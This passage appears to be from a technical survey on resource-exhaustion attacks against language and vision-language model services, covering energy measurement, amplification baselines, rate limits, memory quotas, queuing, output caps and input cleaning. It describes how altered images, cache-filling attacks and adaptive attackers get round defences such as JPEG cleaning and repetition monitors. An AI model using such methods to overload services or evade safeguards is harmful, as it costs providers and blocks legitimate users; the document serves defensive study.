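*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account by a large provider. It reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), or 864 joules, in May 2025. Active accelerators used 0.14 Wh of this, processors and main memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02. Counting only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres lowered the figure to 0.10 Wh.

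| Figure | Energy | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, median text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | Accelerators, processors, memory, idle machines, cooling |
| The same, narrow method | 0.10 Wh | Accelerators in the most efficient data centres |
| ChatGPT, average prompt, June 2025 | 0.34 Wh | Not stated |
| Open models, conversation, January 2026 | 0.05 Wh | GPUs, in each model's most efficient set-up |
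| Open models, problem-solving with reasoning, January 2026 | 1.28 Wh | The same |

The ChatGPT figure comes from a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Elsworth and colleagues point out that he gave no method, so nobody can say whether the figure is higher than Google's. In 2025, the French company Mistral published carbon and water figures for a 400-token answer, which are no easier to compare.

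Google's 2025 figure for energy per median prompt is of limited use for planning against attacks. Elsworth and colleagues divided each model's total energy by its number of prompts, ranked the models by the result, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt, so a 50-token answer and a 5,000-token answer from the same model count equally. They chose the median because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, but those are the prompts that matter to a defender. The figure may also be far from the current one, because energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in the preceding year.

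The figures for open models, 184 and 4,625 joules, are averages from Chung and colleagues, measured with the method of *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), an open-source set of tests that imitates real serving conditions. The choice of method can affect the result as much as the choice of model. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Elsworth and colleagues found that one published measurement was equivalent to about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour and another to 3,600. Some benchmarks process one request at a time, which wastes most of a large GPU's capacity.

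MLPerf, a family of industry benchmarks, also covers energy use. *MLPerf Power* (2024) analyses 1,841 results from systems ranging from tiny sensors to data centres. MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmarks, warns against measuring only the machine-learning components. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that 27 organisations submitted inference results in the September 2025 round, but only two submissions included power measurements.

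Most results for images report speed. In MLPerf Inference v6.0, Red Hat ran Qwen3-VL-235B, a large VLM, on eight B200 GPUs and processed 79 samples a second. At an assumed 1,000 watts per GPU, the GPUs alone would have used about 100 joules per sample. Chung and colleagues' comparison of text, image and video is more informative about energy, although it covers only GPUs and gives energy per token.

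MLPerf Endpoints, the newest benchmark in the family, reports throughput per kilowatt of provisioned power, which is the power set aside for a machine and not necessarily what it draws. Nvidia (2026) gives results for Kimi K3, a large open model. Its GB300 system produced 2,210 tokens a second on 60 kilowatts, or about 27 joules per token. In provisional results, its newer Vera Rubin system produced 41,414 tokens a second on 101 kilowatts, or about 2.4 joules per token. Each user received at least 50 tokens a second in both tests, but the older system handled 48 requests at once and the newer one handled 1,024. Using one set-up's joules per token to estimate the other's would give an answer wrong by a factor of eleven.

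### What the EU requires providers to document

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI includes the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). A developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computational resources used. Signatories to the Transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit to keeping this documentation up to date (European Commission, 2025).

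The annex doesn't require providers to report energy per request, separate figures for images, or the most energy a single request can use. It's also unclear how far the duty extends beyond training. The item comes directly after one about the computation used to train the model, but MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as also covering operation. Such documentation would therefore do little to help a business estimate the cost of an attack.

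More detailed rules may follow. In April and May 2026 the Commission consulted developers for a study on measuring AI's energy use, including inference. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study will inform a measurement framework for the Act and the design of a possible energy label. A label based on typical use would not show worst-case energy use.

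### A fair baseline for an attack

An amplification factor is only as good as the ordinary requests in its denominator. Gu and colleagues define it as

AF = M(attack) ÷ median of M(ordinary requests in the matched set),

where M is whatever the tester measures, such as output tokens, seconds or joules. The matched requests must use the same model, generation settings, hardware, batch size and number of simultaneous requests. They should also be of the same kind, so that a request for a description isn't compared with a yes-or-no question. For an altered picture, the best comparison is the unaltered original with the same question.

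Using the median length of ordinary answers as the baseline keeps one unusual request from distorting the result. Suppose five ordinary answers have 60, 70, 80, 90 and 700 tokens, and the attack produces 800. The attack's output is 10 times the median of 80 tokens, but only 4 times the mean of 200.

Testers must choose the matched set without using the quantity that the attack increases. If they compared the 800-token answer with ordinary requests that also produced about 800 tokens, the factor would be about 1 and the attack would seem to have no effect. Matching requests by response time and then reporting the increase in energy causes the same problem less obviously, because the attack also increases response time. Gu and colleagues recommend fixing the set beforehand, based on the task and the length of unmanipulated answers.

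Differences in server load can make a harmless picture look like an attack. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5. A tester who measured ordinary requests on a busy server and the suspected attack on a quiet one could therefore report that a harmless picture raised the energy per token by that factor. In the JouleShare experiments, a request's output length also varied with the other requests in its batch, in one case by 305 tokens, even though the model always chose the most likely token. An increase of a few dozen tokens in a single run is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

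Gu and colleagues add several rules about reporting:

- Timing one altered picture a hundred times shows how noisy the clock is. It doesn't show how well the attack works on other pictures, so it counts as one sample.
- If the ordinary value is zero, the factor has no meaning, and the tester should give the absolute change. If the value is very small, as with a two-token answer, the tester should state it next to the factor.
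- The attacker's costs should include failed attempts, with the one-off work of preparing an attack kept separate from the cost of each use. The victim's costs should include only the extra work.

### Measures for the whole service

To find out whether an attack slows other users, a tester has to compare whole workloads, one with the attack and one without, in which the same ordinary requests arrive at the same times. The tester should let the scheduler change the batch size, since smaller batches may be part of the harm.

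Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the median, 95th and 99th percentile of response time. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99 per cent of requests finish. Providers should also calculate these figures separately for ordinary users. If 980 ordinary requests take 5 seconds each and 20 hostile ones take 60, the 99th percentile for all 1,000 is 60 seconds, even though every ordinary request took the usual 5 seconds. The provider of a live service doesn't know which requests are hostile, but it can calculate percentiles for each customer and check whether response times rise for many customers at once.

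Goodput, the number of useful requests completed per unit of time, shows harm that throughput doesn't. A server that writes 4,000 tokens a second can complete 20 answers a second if each answer is 200 tokens long. If hostile requests take up 3,000 of those tokens, the server can complete only five useful answers a second. Its throughput is unchanged, but its goodput has fallen by 75 per cent. In an experiment, testers know which requests are useful. A live service has to use a substitute, such as the number of answers that finish on time and that the user doesn't cancel.

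Different measurements support different alarms:

| Measurement | What a sudden change may mean |
|---|---|
| Token-steps of cache for one customer | Very long answers or large inputs, perhaps before anyone else has to wait |
| 95th or 99th percentile of time to first token, across customers | A queue, or a full cache that blocks new requests |
| Time per output token, across customers | A crowded cache, or repeated recomputation |
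| Goodput, with steady throughput | Work that crowds out useful requests |
| Tokens and spending per hour for one account | A denial-of-wallet attack or stolen credentials |
| CPU time and main memory per upload | Files that take a lot of work to unpack |

Latency alarms won't detect a denial-of-wallet attack on a service that adds machines automatically, and spending alarms may miss an outage that costs the attacker only a few dollars.

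Alarm levels also have to allow for legitimate sessions whose context grows over time. Nvidia reports that in the agent sessions behind MLPerf Endpoints, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. A fixed alarm at 100,000 tokens would flag ordinary long sessions, so a provider would do better to compare each session with others at the same stage.

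A provider also can't test at low load and extrapolate to higher loads, because performance can change abruptly from one level of use to the next. For this reason, MLCommons (2026) has MLPerf Endpoints participants measure time to first token, throughput and response time at several levels of simultaneous use, and it doesn't draw smooth lines between the results. An attack test should therefore include the load the provider handles in its busiest hour.

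For a robot or vehicle, the share of answers that miss their deadline is more useful than a percentile. Gu and colleagues prefer to report the absolute increase in this share rather than the ratio, which would be undefined if the robot had missed no deadlines before the attack. If an attack raises missed deadlines from 0.1 to 2 per cent, the increase is 1.9 percentage points and the ratio is 20. They also suggest recording the longest run of consecutive misses and how long the system takes to recover afterwards. Twenty late answers spread over a day may be harmless, but twenty in a row could leave a robot without guidance throughout.

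## Limits on tokens, memory and spending

A provider can limit how much computation a request uses without deciding whether its sender is hostile. A cap on answer length stops an excessively long answer whether an altered picture or a badly worded question caused it. Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that attackers can learn to fool a program that classifies inputs, whereas a cap doesn't classify anything. A cap does restrict legitimate users who need more than it allows, and the operator's choice of threshold determines how many are affected.

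### Limiting work or limiting results

Capping the work that enters a stage protects that stage, but capping the results that leave it protects only later stages, unless the stage stops working as soon as it reaches the cap. Gu and colleagues give the example of object detectors, which propose many overlapping boxes around objects in a picture and then compare the boxes to remove duplicates. One team set a popular detector to return at most 10 boxes. Under four attacks, it then returned 6 to 8 boxes instead of 152 to 300. But the software applied the limit after comparing the boxes, so the drop isn't evidence that the comparison took any less work.

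TrackShield, a defence for software that follows objects from one video frame to the next, limits how many objects enter the slow matching stage. Under attack, this limit alone cut tracking time from 140 to 13 milliseconds per frame. In a different tracker, another slow step ran before the limit and still took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking.

In a VLM, an output cap limits both the length of the output and the work of decoding, because each output token takes one decoding step. But prefill finishes before the first output token appears, so a request with 50,000 visual tokens takes the same prefill work whether its output cap is 1 or 10,000 tokens. To limit prefill, the provider has to count the input tokens before prefill starts, and it has to apply any limits on encoding and decompression even earlier.

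### Images, frames and files

A cap on pixels, frames and total visual tokens limits the work of encoding and prefill and the initial size of the cache, if the server checks it early enough. The server should count bytes while it downloads a file, read a picture's dimensions before decompressing the rest, and add up the visual tokens of all the pictures before encoding the first. Several of the flaws in open serving software described earlier came from a missing or misplaced check of this kind.

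Input limits do nothing about long answers. A thumbnail of 200 × 200 pixels with a short puzzle beside it passes all of them.

These limits hurt people who need fine detail or long recordings. A service can either reject an oversized picture or shrink it. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch, for example, measures 2,480 × 3,508 pixels and covers 8,580 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. To fit the page into 2,500 patches, the service has to shrink the letters to about 54 per cent of their original height. The model may then misread the small print without warning the user, whereas if the service rejects the page, the user at least knows to crop it.

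### Rate limits counted in tokens

The next limit applies to everything an account sends within a minute or a day. Many services use a token bucket, a counter that rises at a steady rate up to a maximum and falls with each request. These "tokens" are units of allowance and need not be the model's tokens. When the bucket is empty, the service refuses requests until the bucket refills.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's guide to the same subject describe different ways of counting:

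| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Requests, input tokens and output tokens, each per minute | Requests and tokens, each per minute or per day |
| How the output cap counts | It doesn't; only tokens actually written count | A request counts as its output cap or an estimate from its text length, whichever is larger |
| Where the limit applies | Organisation, with optional lower limits for its workspaces | Organisation and project |

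In November 2026, organisations on Anthropic's lowest standard tier could send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute, and receive up to 400,000 output tokens a minute. An account that receives 100-token answers reaches the request and output limits together, at 4,000 answers a minute, but the output limit allows only 100 answers a minute if each is 4,000 tokens long. An attacker who makes answers forty times as long therefore gets no more output from the account than an ordinary customer could.

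OpenAI's method counts the longest answer a request could produce against the customer's rate limit. Under the guide's sample limit of 150,000 tokens a minute, fifteen requests with a cap of 10,000 tokens each would use up the allowance, even if each answer had only 100 tokens. This protects the provider against unexpectedly long answers but penalises customers who leave the cap high out of caution. Anthropic tells its customers that a high output cap has no disadvantage for their rate limit, so they have less reason to set a low one.

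Neither method limits how much memory an account occupies at once. Each ordinary user in the experiment with Qwen3-8B received a token every 35 milliseconds, or about 1,700 a minute. At that speed, an account could keep about 230 answers running without exceeding 400,000 output tokens a minute. If each request included a picture of 2,000 visual tokens, the pictures alone would need 460,000 tokens of cache, two and a half times what the GPU in that experiment could hold.

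Token limits also don't count the work of unpacking image files. A limit of 2 million input tokens a minute allows 418 pictures of the maximum size, at 4,784 tokens each. If each measured 8,000 × 8,000 pixels before the service shrank it, the server would have to unpack about 80 GB of pixels a minute. Anthropic's default input limits exclude tokens read from an earlier request's cache, so a customer who reuses 80 per cent of the input can send 10 million tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million. The server skips the prefill for the cached tokens, but it still has to keep them in memory and read them during decoding.

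An attacker can also open more accounts. Anthropic may start new organisations below its standard limits and raise them as the account builds a history, which makes a new account less useful to an attacker. OpenAI also limits sudden growth. Once an organisation sends 1 million input tokens a minute, it should increase its traffic by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes. At that rate, growing to 10 million tokens a minute takes an hour and a half, which gives the provider time to react. A news site whose traffic jumps after a major event faces the same delay.

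Limits for a whole organisation don't protect its users from one another. OpenAI sets its limits per organisation, according to *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, so one visitor to a shop's chatbot can use up the shop's entire allowance unless the shop adds its own limit per visitor, which OpenAI recommends. Refused requests also count towards OpenAI's per-minute limits, so an app that keeps resending them can prolong its own outage.

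### Reserving memory before a request starts

Admission control decides whether a request may start now, must wait or should go elsewhere. The safest rule admits a request only if its longest possible answer fits into the remaining memory. The number of equal requests that fit is

memory ÷ (bytes per token × (input tokens + output cap)),

rounded down. Suppose a server has 20 GiB, or 21.5 billion bytes, for the KV cache. At 147,456 bytes per token, as in Qwen3 8B, that is room for about 145,600 tokens. A request with 2,096 input tokens and an output cap of 2,000 needs at most 4,096, so 35 such requests fit. If the customer raises the cap to 30,672, the total becomes 32,768 and only 4 fit, even though the picture and the question are the same and the model may still answer in one sentence.

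This rule prevents the evictions that the Fill and Squeeze attack relies on, because no running request can outgrow its space, but requests can still queue. An attacker who declares high output caps can reserve most of the memory without using it, as happened with SGLang's reservations. Customers with long documents wait longest, since the server has to find a large amount of free memory at once for them while small requests keep starting.

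Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving*, tested a router that separates short requests from long ones by adding the estimated prompt length to the output cap. It sends requests of up to 8,192 tokens to one pool of servers and longer ones to another, unless the preferred pool is overloaded and the other can take the request. An early version used only the prompt length, so it sent short prompts with very long answers to the pool for short requests, where they caused waves of evictions.

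The team simulated Llama 3 70B with requests modelled on two collections of real text traffic, one from Microsoft's Azure cloud and one from a public chatbot site.

| Azure traffic, servers at 90% load | One pool | Two pools |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs for 1,000 requests a second | 358 | 208 |
| Eviction rate | 47.3% | 8.7% |
| Out-of-memory crashes per hour | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 99th-percentile time to first token | 1.82 s | 1.71 s |

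With the chatbot traffic, the GPU saving was 31 per cent instead of 42 per cent. Most of the reliability improvement came from the short pool, where the eviction rate was only 1.2 per cent. The rate in the long pool was still 38.6 per cent.

The simulation did not include an attacker. Someone who asked for very long answers would mainly compete with other users of the long pool, which benefits everyone else. The risk to the short pool is harder to judge. *Token-Budget-Aware Pool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a closely related study, states that the short pool will have zero evictions "by construction". That holds only if memory can hold a full-length request in every slot. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, the short pool has 128 slots. By their own formula, 128 requests of 8,192 tokens need about 344 GB of cache. That is roughly twice the total memory of the two A100 GPUs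 that run each copy of the model, and the weights also take up some of that memory. The pool works because most requests are far shorter than the threshold, but an attacker could send many that are just below it.

The router also estimates tokens from the number of bytes in the text. For images, it would have to use their dimensions and the model's rule for counting image tokens.

### Memory quotas for each tenant

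Unlike a rate limit, a memory quota limits how much of the cache one customer can hold at a time. If four customers share the 20 GiB equally, each can hold about 36,400 tokens, enough for eight requests of 4,096 tokens or one of 32,768. Wang and colleagues conclude that a quota below the level at which the cache fills up would stop any single customer from carrying out the first stage of Fill and Squeeze.

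The quota has to apply to the person or company that pays. If it applies to each account, four free accounts can fill the memory in this example. The quota also doesn't limit how long a customer holds memory, so a customer can occupy a quarter of the cache all day unless a cap on output length ends the answers.

Strict quotas waste memory when other customers are idle. A customer with two 32,768-token documents would have to process them one after the other, even with three-quarters of the cache empty. A provider can lend out the idle space, but when the customer it is reserved for returns, the server must evict the borrower's requests or make that customer wait.

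### Taking turns

Fair queuing keeps a separate line for each customer and serves the lines in turn. If an attacker has 100 requests waiting and another customer has one, at most one of the attacker's requests starts before the customer's, rather than all 100. The system should allot turns by tokens rather than requests, because otherwise a customer with 10,000-token answers gets 100 times as much service as one with 100-token answers.

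This would remove most of the blocking that Fill and Squeeze causes at the head of the queue, but it would free no memory. Wang and colleagues also warn that aggressive fairness can starve legitimate users with long inputs, because each turn uses up so much of their share.

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares turn-taking with its own, more elaborate scheduler, which gives each user a queue and a score. When a request finishes, the system compares its running time, GPU use, memory use, and input and output length with those of earlier ordinary requests. Unusually heavy requests lower the user's score, and users with higher scores go first. Users who have waited a long time regain points.

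The experiments covered six text models and three text attacks, mostly with ten users who sent five requests each. In the best case, ordinary users completed nearly 500 per cent more requests per minute than under first-come order and about 200 per cent more than under round robin, which takes one request from each user in turn. These figures imply that round robin alone roughly doubled ordinary users' throughput, so a provider can get a useful part of the benefit from a very simple rule.

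Without an attack, PD3F was faster than first-come order with four of the six models, but with Llama 70B the same work took 7,916 seconds instead of 4,750. These results are less reassuring than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they describe PD3F's performance as comparable to that of the other schedulers. New users also start with a full score, and the system can judge a request only after doing the work, so an attacker who keeps opening accounts would get good treatment for the first request from each.

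### Priority for known customers

In the GateDrain study, Gu and colleagues tested a defence called Bounded Escalation against altered pictures that overload a shared cloud model. The defence combines three controls. Each sender has a token bucket that holds five requests and refills at 0.69 requests a second. Anonymous requests can occupy only half of the 64 places in the queue. Logged-in customers go first, although the server doesn't interrupt a request it has already started. An optional fourth control is a single bucket shared by all anonymous users, which refills at about 15 requests a second.

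The hardest test spread the attack over 250 identities, each sending an average of one cloud request every ten seconds. The table gives 99th-percentile response times for legitimate users' requests that the cloud accepted.

| Controls | Logged-in users | All legitimate users | Legitimate anonymous requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Bucket for each sender | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
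| Reserved places | 886 ms | 878 ms | 1.9% |
| Priority | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| All three | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| All three and the shared bucket | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Per-sender buckets failed because every identity stayed far below its limit. They had cut the delay for logged-in users to 252 milliseconds when the same attack came from only 25 identities. Giving logged-in users priority protected them almost completely, but it shifted the delay to anonymous users and made the overall result worse than with no defence.

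Only the shared bucket cut the delay for all legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, and it did so by refusing half of the legitimate anonymous requests. The attacker sent 25 cloud requests a second and the legitimate anonymous users about 6, and the bucket let through 15 of the 31. It could not tell the two groups apart, so each lost about 52 per cent of its requests. The attacker can still shut out anonymous users by sending more, even though the server stays fast. At 100 attack requests a second, the same bucket would refuse about 86 per cent of legitimate anonymous requests.

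Gu and colleagues also tried the shared bucket without the other three controls. This simpler defence was nearly as good as the complete version. It refused 52 per cent of anonymous requests, and the 99th-percentile delay across all legitimate users was 94 milliseconds. The complete version was more useful when the operator relaxed the shared limit. At 32 requests a second, it refused only 3 per cent of legitimate anonymous requests and kept the delay for logged-in users at 76 milliseconds, but the 99th-percentile delay for anonymous users reached 1.8 seconds.

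Refused users in this simulation got the small model's answer instead, which lowered the estimated accuracy for all legitimate users from 89.7 to 85.5 per cent. Most VLM services have no such fallback, so a refused user would get an error message.

### Output and reasoning caps

An output cap is the most direct protection against looping answers, and it works even if tampering has removed the model's ability to stop. It has to cover hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. It doesn't limit the computation needed to process inputs or the number of requests.

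A token cap is hard to choose because tasks differ in how many tokens they need. A shop's chatbot rarely needs more than a few hundred, so a cap of 500 harms almost nobody, but reasoning models have no such natural limit. In the ReasoningBomb tests, competition mathematics took an average of about 11,900 tokens and the attack prompts about 18,800. A cap of 4,000 would stop most of the extra work from the attack, but it would also cut off many of the mathematics problems before the model reached an answer. Users who waited and got no answer will probably try again, which adds to the provider's computing costs. A program that expects a complete data file may fail on a truncated one. Providers can reduce the damage by setting different caps for different tasks, as long as the sender can't choose the most generous one.

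PD3F uses a softer cap that depends on the user's score:

cap = shortest cap + (score ÷ starting score) × (system maximum − shortest cap).

The shortest cap is twice the length of the average answer. If answers average 200 tokens and the system maximum is 8,000, a new user gets the full 8,000 and a user whose score has halved gets 4,200. Once an answer passes the user's cap, the software raises the likelihood of the end-of-sequence token, especially if the answer repeats itself, rather than cutting the text off. In tests with a high share of hostile requests, this roughly halved the total processing time. The answer may end at a more natural point than under a hard cap, but only the system maximum guarantees that it ends.

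Other methods make no such guarantee at all, and Gu and colleagues' survey ranks them by strength:

| Method | How it shortens reasoning | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Token counter in the server | Stops the model at a fixed number | A maximum for every request |
| Conformal Thinking | Stops when the model is confident enough or unlikely to improve | A statistical error rate, under stated assumptions |
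| CoT-Valve | Adjusts the weights to favour shorter reasoning | Nothing; the average on one set of school mathematics fell from 741 to 225 tokens |
| Concise CoT | Asks the model to be brief | Nothing; answers became about 48 per cent shorter |

Telling the model to be brief saves money on ordinary traffic. But the model may ignore the instruction, a client that controls the prompt can delete it, and text hidden in a document can still make the model work through a long puzzle. According to the survey, the savings come from ordinary questions, and the methods' resistance to attacks such as OverThink and ReasoningBomb has not yet been established.

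### Time limits

A time limit stops a request after a fixed number of seconds. It covers delays that token limits miss, such as a slow download from a web address or a video that takes minutes to decode. It saves resources only if the server cancels the work. If only the user's app stops waiting, the GPU may keep generating the answer.

During an attack, a time limit can cut off ordinary users' answers. At 35 milliseconds per token, a 60-second limit allows about 1,700 tokens. Under the Fill and Squeeze attack, ordinary users of Qwen3-8B received a token only every 194 milliseconds, so the same limit would have allowed them about 310. Users who tried again would have added to the load. A provider can avoid this by limiting the number of decoding steps and applying time limits only to downloads, file preparation and requests that have stopped making progress.

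For a robot, the time limit has to match the deadline by which the robot needs the model's answer. If the model hasn't answered by then, the robot gets no answer, so its software needs a safe action to take instead.

### Limits on an agent's whole task

An attacker can stay within every limit on individual requests and still overload an agent. The malicious tool server in *Beyond Max Tokens* did this under a cap of 16,384 tokens per generation. Gu and colleagues conclude that limits on separate stages don't limit the total unless one counter covers all the stages.

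A limit of 20,000 output tokens for the entire task would have stopped that attack during the second full-length generation. The ordinary tasks in the earlier examples used between 87 and about 1,300 tokens, far below that limit.

The counter should include input as well as output. The agent in the earlier example, which keeps every screenshot, would send 3.4 million visual tokens over its first fifty requests, even if it wrote very little. The counter should also include the number of tool calls and the computation used by safety filters and any sub-agents the agent starts. If a sub-agent runs under a separate account, the counter misses its computation.

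These budgets hurt people with large but legitimate jobs. An agent that runs out of tokens after changing half the files in a program may leave the program broken. The operator can save the agent's progress and ask the user to approve a larger budget before the current one runs out.

Few experiments have tested complete systems. Gu and colleagues found no defence in their survey that had limited a hostile workload from the first stage to the final result. The closest evidence comes from AESOP, an attack on a chain of several models. When its developers added buffers with fixed limits, batching and confidence thresholds to the system, the operator had to either let throughput collapse or discard 96.7 per cent of the data.

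### Spending caps

A spending cap is the last limit to take effect, because it depends on the total bill. It limits the financial loss from a denial-of-wallet attack or a stolen key, whichever model or method the attacker uses. It doesn't prevent the service from slowing down, and an attacker can cause an outage by using up the cap.

Once an organisation reaches Anthropic's monthly cap for its tier, every request fails until the first day of the next month, unless the organisation gets a higher limit. Customers can set lower caps for the organisation or for single workspaces. These also stop requests, but the customer can raise or remove them at any time.

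OpenAI approves a monthly usage limit for each organisation and lets customers set separate spending limits for the organisation or a project. OpenAI's rate-limit guide advises against retrying after quota or billing errors, which implies that some of these controls block requests. It doesn't specify whether a customer-set limit blocks requests or only triggers an alert, so a business should test this with a low limit before relying on it. As of 2025, Google Cloud's general billing budgets sent alerts but left the service running unless the customer had set up an automatic shut-off.

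The table shows how quickly someone with a stolen key could use up Anthropic's monthly caps through Claude Opus 5.5 alone. The figures are based on the illustrative price of 10 dollars per million output tokens and exclude input charges.

| Tier | Monthly cap | Output limit per minute | Spending per minute | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 400,000 tokens | $4 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
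| Build | $1,000 | 1 million tokens | $10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Scale | $200,000 | 2 million tokens | $20 | about 7 days |

A small company hit by this theft on the third of the month would lose at most 500 dollars, but its app could be offline for four weeks. With alerts alone, the app would stay up, and the theft would cost 1,920 dollars over an eight-hour night or 11,520 dollars over a weekend.

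A company using Anthropic's API can put its public chatbot in a separate workspace with a low spending limit, so that an attack on the chatbot doesn't stop the company's internal tools. It has to create a workspace for this because Anthropic doesn't allow a spending limit on the default one.

The company's own software can also enforce a daily budget. One-thirtieth of 500 dollars is about 17 dollars, which the thief in the example would use up in about four minutes. The app would work again the next day, but the attacker might also return. Limits on each visitor make an attack through the chatbot take more effort. If each visitor can get 20 answers of up to 4,000 tokens, an attacker needs 21 accounts to exhaust the day's budget. With a cap of 500 tokens per answer, the attacker needs 167 accounts.

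## Detecting or cleaning harmful inputs

A cap on output length stops endless loops, but it also cuts off legitimate long answers, such as proofs. Providers could avoid this if they could recognise hostile requests or remove what makes an image harmful. So far, the defences tested on VLMs remove only part of the extra computation these attacks cause, and attackers who know about a defence can often get around it.

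| Defence | Signal | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing, resizing or purifying images | None; it changes every image | Before the vision encoder |
| Flagging unusual text | Improbable wording | Before prefill |
| Predicting answer length | The model's internal state after reading the prompt | Between prefill and decoding |
| Spotting repetition | Repeated phrases or unusual hidden states | During or after decoding |
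| Monitoring accounts | Patterns across many requests | After the first suspicious requests |
| Robust training | None | Before the model goes into service |

### Cleaning the image

Faint alterations to an image depend on precise pixel values, so a server can try to disrupt them before the model encodes the image. The simplest methods compress the image as a JPEG, blur it, resize it or reduce its number of colours. A purifier uses a generative model to redraw the image without the added noise.

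Xing and colleagues tested four simple methods of cleaning input images against the ChronoPatch attack on Qwen3-VL-8B. The attack lengthened answers by 111 per cent without cleaning and by 45 to 68 per cent with it, depending on the method. The team did not adapt its images to these defences, so an attacker who did would probably lose less of the effect.

Cleaning also affects ordinary users. When Xing and colleagues compressed unaltered photographs as a control, average answer length changed by −6 to +12 per cent, depending on the model and the image collection. Blurring can make small print unreadable. Cleaning is also a poor defence against readable signs and puzzles, because a blur strong enough to hide them would hide legitimate text too.

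Weakening an attacker's alterations to an input may not stop the attack. When Fu and colleagues halved the permitted strength of LingoLoop's alterations, Qwen2.5-VL-3B still wrote 991 tokens on average, compared with 1,024 at full strength. But they recalculated the alterations for the lower limit, whereas cleaning damages alterations the attacker has already made, so their result may not apply to cleaning.

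VidDoS uses a visible patch instead of faint noise. Tang and colleagues did not test any cleaning method against it, but they found that a patch in a random position produced 104 tokens, compared with 173 for a patch in its usual corner. Shifting or cropping the frames might therefore weaken the attack without stopping it.

Purifiers have worked better on object detectors. In one test from a survey by Gu and colleagues, four attacks made a detector report between 152 and 300 objects per picture, and a purifier brought this back to the normal five. JPEG compression worked almost as well against three of the four attacks. The test did not measure running time, and none of the attackers adapted to the defence. As of September 2026, Gu and colleagues had found no test of a purifier on images that lengthen a VLM's answers.

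The GateDrain study provides the strongest evidence against cleaning. In it, altered pictures made a small image classifier pass its work to the cloud. Gu and colleagues tested twelve settings of JPEG compression, colour reduction, added noise, filtering and random resizing. The best setting cut the share of pictures sent to the cloud from 99.9 to 85.6 per cent when the attacker ignored the cleaning. Once the attacker accounted for it, the share returned to at least 99.8 per cent in every setting.

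The attacker adapted to random cleaning methods by averaging over many random versions of the cleaned picture when calculating the alteration. JPEG compression rounds numbers, which blocks the usual calculation of how each pixel affects the result, so the attacker passed the picture through the real compression but ignored that step when calculating how to change each pixel.

Even when nobody was attacking, the strongest cleaning settings lowered the small model's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points. They also raised the share of ordinary pictures sent to the cloud from 46.3 per cent to as much as 53.8 per cent, which increased cloud work by up to 16 per cent.

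These figures can't be applied directly to VLMs. The GateDrain attacker knew the classifier's weights and only had to make one prediction less certain, whereas an attack on a VLM has to prolong an answer for hundreds of tokens. However, an attacker who searches for an image by querying a live service, as in ChronoPatch, automatically adapts to the service's cleaning, because every test image passes through it and the search keeps only those that still work.

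### Watching the answer for repetition

A monitor that checks the answer can detect a loop whatever its cause, even tampered weights, which leave no trace in the input. The mildest response is a repetition penalty. In Xing and colleagues' tests, a penalty shortened answers under the ChronoPatch attack by 45 per cent on Qwen3-VL and 66 per cent on InternVL3, more than any other defence they tried. It also altered 94 of 100 ordinary answers from Qwen3-VL and 51 of 100 from InternVL3. An altered answer may be just as good, but a penalty could cause errors in invoices and tables, which often need to repeat words.

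Repetition penalties did not stop LingoLoop or RECITE. Fu and colleagues also tested a stricter rule that forbids the model to use any pair of tokens twice, but LingoLoop still reached the 1,024-token cap. The rule also lengthened other outputs. Ordinary answers tripled from 68 to 207 tokens, probably because the model had to keep finding new wording, and outputs under the older Verbose Images attack rose from 328 tokens to the cap.

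Choosing tokens more randomly doesn't help either. Under the VidDoS attack, Qwen3-VL produced 487 tokens when it always chose the most likely token and 511 at the highest temperature tested, with output capped at 512.

A server can also stop an answer once it becomes too repetitive. Xing and colleagues tested a rule that stops an answer when more than 30 per cent of the four-token sequences in its latest 128 tokens are repeats. The rule stopped only 29 of 100 attack answers on Qwen3-VL and 26 of 100 on InternVL3, reducing average length by 27 and 36 per cent respectively. One likely reason for the misses is that a loop longer than 128 tokens does not repeat within the window.

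Fu and colleagues searched finished answers to LingoLoop attacks for phrases that occurred more than five times. This filter caught 68 per cent of 50 answers when it looked for three-word phrases, but only 36 per cent with seven-word phrases. Because it runs after the answer is complete, it saves no computation on that request, but it can help the provider deal with the sender's next one.

LingoLoop also makes the model's hidden states unusually small, so the team tested a monitor that measures their average size. An answer sets off the alarm if

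average size < normal mean − N × normal standard deviation.

With a larger N, an answer must be more unusual before the monitor flags it. With N = 0, the monitor caught 88 per cent of attacks but wrongly flagged 58 per cent of ordinary answers. With N = 3, it caught 38 per cent and wrongly flagged 4 per cent. The test used only 50 pictures, each in an original and an altered version, so the 4 per cent represents two answers.

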